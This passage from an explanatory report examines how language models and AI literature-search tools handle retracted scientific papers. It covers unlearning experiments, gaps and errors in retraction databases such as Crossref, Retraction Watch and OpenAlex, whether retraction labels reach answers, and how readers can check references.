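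These experiments show a possible mechanism, but the researchers used invented claims and concentrated training on them. Ordinary training data might include a retracted paper a few times and its retraction notice once, among a vast number of other documents. Nobody appears to have traced how particular retraction notices in a model's training data affect its answers.

### Removing a retracted claim after training

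If a model has learned a claim that a journal later retracts, its developer could try to remove the claim through further training, a method called unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the public corpus that includes peS2o. For each claim, they wrote two differently worded sets of questions. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set and checked whether it had also forgotten the answers to the other.

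Before unlearning, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, answered 88% of the first set and 85% of the second in line with the retracted papers. These figures don't measure how much of the retracted literature the model remembers, because the researchers had used OLMo to select questions it could answer, and many questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false. Llama 3 8B, which played no part in the selection, scored 85% and 76%.

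Training OLMo on the first set with a common unlearning method cut its score on that set from 88% to 45%. Its score on the second set, which covered the same claims, fell only from 85% to 78%. Training on the second set had more effect on the other set, lowering the first set's score to 55%. In both cases the model still gave many of the retracted answers when the wording changed.

A different method made Llama forget more, but it also damaged the model's other knowledge. Llama's scores fell to 33% on the set used for unlearning and 13% on the other, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to 51%. Paul and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may lose less.

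## Why do tools that search the literature miss retractions, and which fixes work?

A literature tool can reliably warn about a retraction only if its index records it, and in 2025 several tools had poor retraction data or none. The best available fix is to check each search result against a retraction database, then leave out retracted papers or have the software label them. This should catch most older retractions that the databases record. It can still miss recent retractions, preprint copies and unrecorded retractions, and a label doesn't help if the model leaves it out of the answer.

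### Where the warning gets lost

Some tools lacked good data on retractions. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that until recently "we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". Labenbacher and colleagues suggest a similar cause in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They write that several of the research tools they tested rely on their own databases, which do not regularly update from sources such as PubMed, but add that their test cannot show why a tool missed a retraction.

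An index can also hold an old copy of a paper. When MSK Library searched for its retracted breast cancer paper, the publisher's page and PubMed showed prominent warnings. SciSpace offered a PDF with no retraction mark, probably because it had stored the file before the journal retracted the paper. SciSpace also failed to find the retraction notice, which the journal had published separately.

Publishers mark retractions in different ways, and software that checks for only one kind of label misses the others. Tay traced Undermind's mixed results to this problem, because the tool flagged a retraction only when the title in its records contained "RETRACTED". NISO wrote its 2024 recommended practice to make retraction information more consistent, but publishers don't have to follow it.

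Tools can also miss retractions because a preprint has its own identifier and may carry no notice when the journal version is retracted. Elicit's 138 million papers include preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and SSRN, so a search there could return the preprint of a retracted article.

### Matching each paper to a retraction database

A tool needs an up-to-date list of retractions before it can add the missing warnings. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the documentation for the Retraction Watch Database, the list is free to download and its curators update it every working day. But Crossref warns that an older experimental feed now supplies out-of-date data, so a tool that still uses it would appear to check for retractions while missing the newest ones.

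The software then has to identify each paper, most simply by comparing its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article, with the DOIs in the database. This fails when the database entry has no DOI or when the search has returned a preprint with a different one. The software can fall back on matching titles, but this can confuse one publication with another. About 3% of Gracia's matches by title and year led to a different publication of the same work. Those matches were errors in Gracia's count, but a tool needs matches like them to check the journal version of a preprint it has found.

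The next step is to look up the right record. A retraction notice has its own DOI, so Crossref holds one record for the notice and another for the paper. In Crossref's example, the notice's record has an "update-to" field, which lists the DOI of the retracted paper. The paper's own record has an "updated-by" field. If a developer searched Crossref for retractions and saved the DOIs of the results, the list would contain the notices' DOIs instead of the papers', so software using it would flag the notices and pass the retracted papers as valid.

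Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, reports that OpenAlex wrongly marks 40,430 retraction notices as retracted papers. One is the notice for a paper claiming superconductivity near room temperature, which *Nature* retracted in 2023. If the count is right, a tool that excludes everything OpenAlex marks as retracted will also exclude many of the documents that explain why papers were retracted.

Finally, the software has to distinguish between types of notice. The Retraction Watch Database also lists corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, so a tool that treats every entry as a retraction will produce false alarms. OpenAlex made this mistake between December 2023 and March 2024. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024) explain in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* that OpenAlex reduced the different notices to a single true-or-false field, "is_retracted". As a result, it marked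 about 2,300 papers as retracted that had received only a correction or an expression of concern. These made up roughly 5% of all the works it then marked as retracted.

One of the papers wrongly marked as retracted introduced a widely cited laboratory test for the COVID-19 virus and had only had minor corrections. Portenoy (2024) announced OpenAlex's fix in *Retractions data update* on the day the two researchers reported the problem. The error remained in two downloadable copies of the catalogue, so any tool built on them would have kept the false retraction labels.

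### How much the databases miss

Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive database would need more resources than anyone has, because "someone has to do it all by hand". In 2023, neither Crossref nor the Retraction Watch Database was complete. According to Information Today Europe's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref, while the Retraction Watch Database held 43,000. Together they held about 50,000. These figures imply that only about 7,000 retractions were in both. Retraction Watch had about 86% of the combined total and Crossref about 28%.

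*Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* also found frequent disagreement in a wider comparison of retraction lists from Crossref, Retraction Watch and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. The sources disagreed on the status of 21% of papers. This is a better measure of the problem than how many papers appeared on all four lists, because an index cannot flag a paper it doesn't cover. All four listed only 3% of the 49,924 papers that at least one source listed as retracted.

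These figures seem to conflict with Gracia's finding that OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers (99%) in October 2026, mostly because the comparisons measure different things. Gracia drew the sample from the Retraction Watch Database, which also supplies OpenAlex with retraction data. The 99% therefore measures how often OpenAlex flags retractions already in that database, and it doesn't account for retractions missing from both. The sample also contained only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so the rate for recent retractions could be much lower.

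Crossref now distributes the publishers' reports and the Retraction Watch data together, which makes it easier for a tool to use both, but not every tool appears to do so. In a March 2026 forum post, *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero described a paper that Zotero did not show as retracted, although its publisher had reported the retraction to Crossref by December 1, 2025. The user suspected that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch Database. This is one unconfirmed report, but tools that rely on a single source can be expected to miss retractions in this way.

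Predicting retractions cannot fill the gaps. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how likely a biomedical paper is to be retracted, but its estimates do not show whether a journal has retracted the paper.

### What the companies changed

The only published before-and-after test of this fix involved Consensus, which cited 18 of the 21 retracted cancer-imaging papers in June 2025. The company then began combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When MIT Technology Review repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five.

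A fall of 13 papers is too large to explain by chance. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked Consensus each question twice, the mark changed about a quarter of the time across all five kinds of question. At that rate, about five of the 21 results might change between two runs, and some of those changes would cancel out. The new data probably caused most of the improvement.

The retest shows less about how well the fix works in general, because it used the same 21 papers from one field. The magazine also did not report whether Consensus could still find valid papers on the same topics. The count would have fallen too if the company had made its search more restrictive in other ways. Even if the fix accounts for the whole drop, Consensus still cited about a quarter of the papers, and the magazine did not say whether those five citations came with a warning.

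Elicit told the magazine in 2025 that it removed papers that OpenAlex flagged as retracted and was "still working on aggregating sources of retractions". It had referenced five of the 21 papers in June. If the filter was already running then, it missed those five, perhaps because OpenAlex had not flagged them or because Elicit had found other copies. According to an Elicit help page online in September 2026, its reports draw on weekly updates from two other research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. The page doesn't mention retractions, so users can't tell from it how quickly Elicit removes a retracted paper.

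Ai2 was the most direct of the four companies. It told the magazine that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied that it did "not ever claim to be 100% accurate", which does not address retractions. Both statements date from 2025 and may no longer describe the products. Consensus does not appear to have published a newer account of its method.

### Whether a label reaches the answer

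A tool can have the right data and still give no warning. Tay found that scite assistant and Primo Research Assistant retrieved records correctly marked as retracted and summarized the papers without mentioning the retractions. In MSK Library's test, the text Elicit displayed had "RETRACTED" throughout, but Elicit's summary didn't mention it.

Tools also miss retractions in uploaded files. Tay gave several tools, including ChatGPT with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, a PDF with a large retraction stamp across the page. None of them warned about the retraction when asked for a summary. Tay thinks the software that extracts text from PDFs often loses the stamp. But Tay also notes that tools can identify the retraction when asked about it directly, so the stamp must sometimes reach the model.

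The best evidence that labels can help comes from Gracia's test on EU law. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages, in both orders, and asked which version was correct and applicable.

| What the models saw | Correct version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the law, and labels marking the original and the correction | 92.9% |

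Without labels, the models did hardly better than chance. The four larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second, and picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, those four were right 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, was right only 65% of the time.

This test did not involve retracted papers, and it was easier than what a literature tool has to do. The prompt stated that one version came from a correction, the labels identified that version, and the question was which version to trust. When a user asks for a summary of the evidence on a drug, the model has to detect the label and mention it without being asked about retractions, which the tools in Tay's tests often failed to do.

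Labels therefore seem to work well only when the question is about a text's status. This supports Tay's advice to developers that software should use a fixed rule to insert the word "retracted" beside the citation, and also give the model the retraction notice as context. The reader then sees a warning even if the model ignores the notice.

### Leaving retracted papers out or labelling them

Developers disagree about what to do with a paper once they have identified it as retracted. Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant leave such papers out of their answers, according to Tay, who recommends this as the default. The main advantage of leaving them out is that it doesn't depend on the model including a retraction label in its answer.

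EBSCO, a company that runs research databases, argues for labelling retracted papers because they can help historians understand how a field reached a consensus, and the notices can help researchers learn from the mistakes. Leaving papers out also fails the people who most need the warning, because someone who already relies on a retracted study and asks about it by name won't learn of the retraction from a tool that can't find the study.

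Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly, while general chatbots should usually label them, because chatbot users may have historical or methodological reasons for asking. Yuanxi Fu, an information scientist, is more concerned about the general public, and told MIT Technology Review that people outside science "should be warned that these are retracted papers".

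The effect of leaving out a retracted paper also depends on why it was retracted. Readers lose little when a tool leaves out a duplicate publication if the original is in the index, as with Wansink's soy study. But excluding a paper retracted for lack of consent may remove the only report of a sound result. If the index records retraction only as true or false, designers can't treat the two cases differently.

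Labelling retracted papers, rather than silently dropping them, also helps users catch false alarms. When OpenAlex wrongly marked the COVID-19 test paper as retracted, a tool that labelled it and linked to the notice would have let the user discover the mistake.

How a tool should handle retracted papers probably depends more on the user's question than on the type of tool. For a general question about the evidence, leaving them out is safer. If the user names or uploads a paper that has been retracted, the tool should show the retraction and the reason for it. Tay proposes a similar approach, in which tools exclude retracted papers by default but let users include them with a clear label.

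### Removing the claim from the model

Filtering search results does not affect what a model learned in training, and unlearning is not yet a good way to remove it. In their August 2026 study, Paul and colleagues also tested unlearning on claims from medical and computer science papers, with results similar to those for retracted papers. For medical claims, OLMo's score fell from 79% to 36% on the questions it was trained to forget, but only from 66% to 61% on differently worded questions about the same claims. For computer science claims, the scores fell from 94% to 58% and from 89% to 88%, respectively.

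The method that made Llama forget more was again destructive. Llama's scores on the two sets of medical questions fell to 27% and 15%, and its score on the general-knowledge test fell from 65% to 47%.

Even if developers could reliably train a model to forget retracted claims, they would have to repeat the training as journals retracted more papers, and the model could still pick up a forgotten claim from a search result. For now, it is more practical to check the answer after the model has written it, as Labenbacher and colleagues recommend. Software can look up every cited paper in a retraction database before the user sees the answer, whether the citation came from a search or from the model's memory. This check will not catch a retracted claim that the model repeats without a citation.

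### A score for comparing tools

Developers also need to measure whether these fixes work. One option is Chauhan's score from *Dead Science Walking*, which is 1 minus the share of an answer's supporting citations that are to retracted papers without a warning. An answer with no supporting citations scores 1.

If an answer has 20 supporting citations and two of them are to retracted papers without a warning, its score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, even if its conclusion depends entirely on one of those two papers. Adding 20 valid citations would raise the score to 0.95 without making the conclusion any better supported. An answer that repeats a retracted claim without any citations gets a perfect score of 1.

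Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998, so tools would be hard to tell apart unless the questions covered topics with many retractions. Reporting separately whether the main conclusion depends on a retracted paper would also help. The score relies on Retraction Watch and Crossref data, so it counts a citation of a retracted paper as valid if neither has recorded the retraction.

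### How to check a reference

The most reliable check is to follow the DOI to the journal's page and look for a retraction label or a link to a notice. Some PDFs carry a "Check for updates" button, called Crossmark, which shows the paper's current status. But as Science Editor explains, Crossmark depends on Crossref's records, so it can miss a retraction that the publisher never reported.

An important reference is also worth checking in the Retraction Watch Database, and in PubMed if the subject is biomedical. If the reference is a preprint, the reader should search by title for a journal version and check that too. Reference managers such as Zotero can flag retracted papers automatically, which helps with a long list, but a paper without a flag may still have been retracted.

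If there is a notice, the reader should read what it covers before discarding the claim. It may describe fabricated data, a duplicate publication or an error that a replacement paper has corrected. Anyone planning to publish should repeat the check shortly before submission, because a journal may have retracted a paper since the first check.
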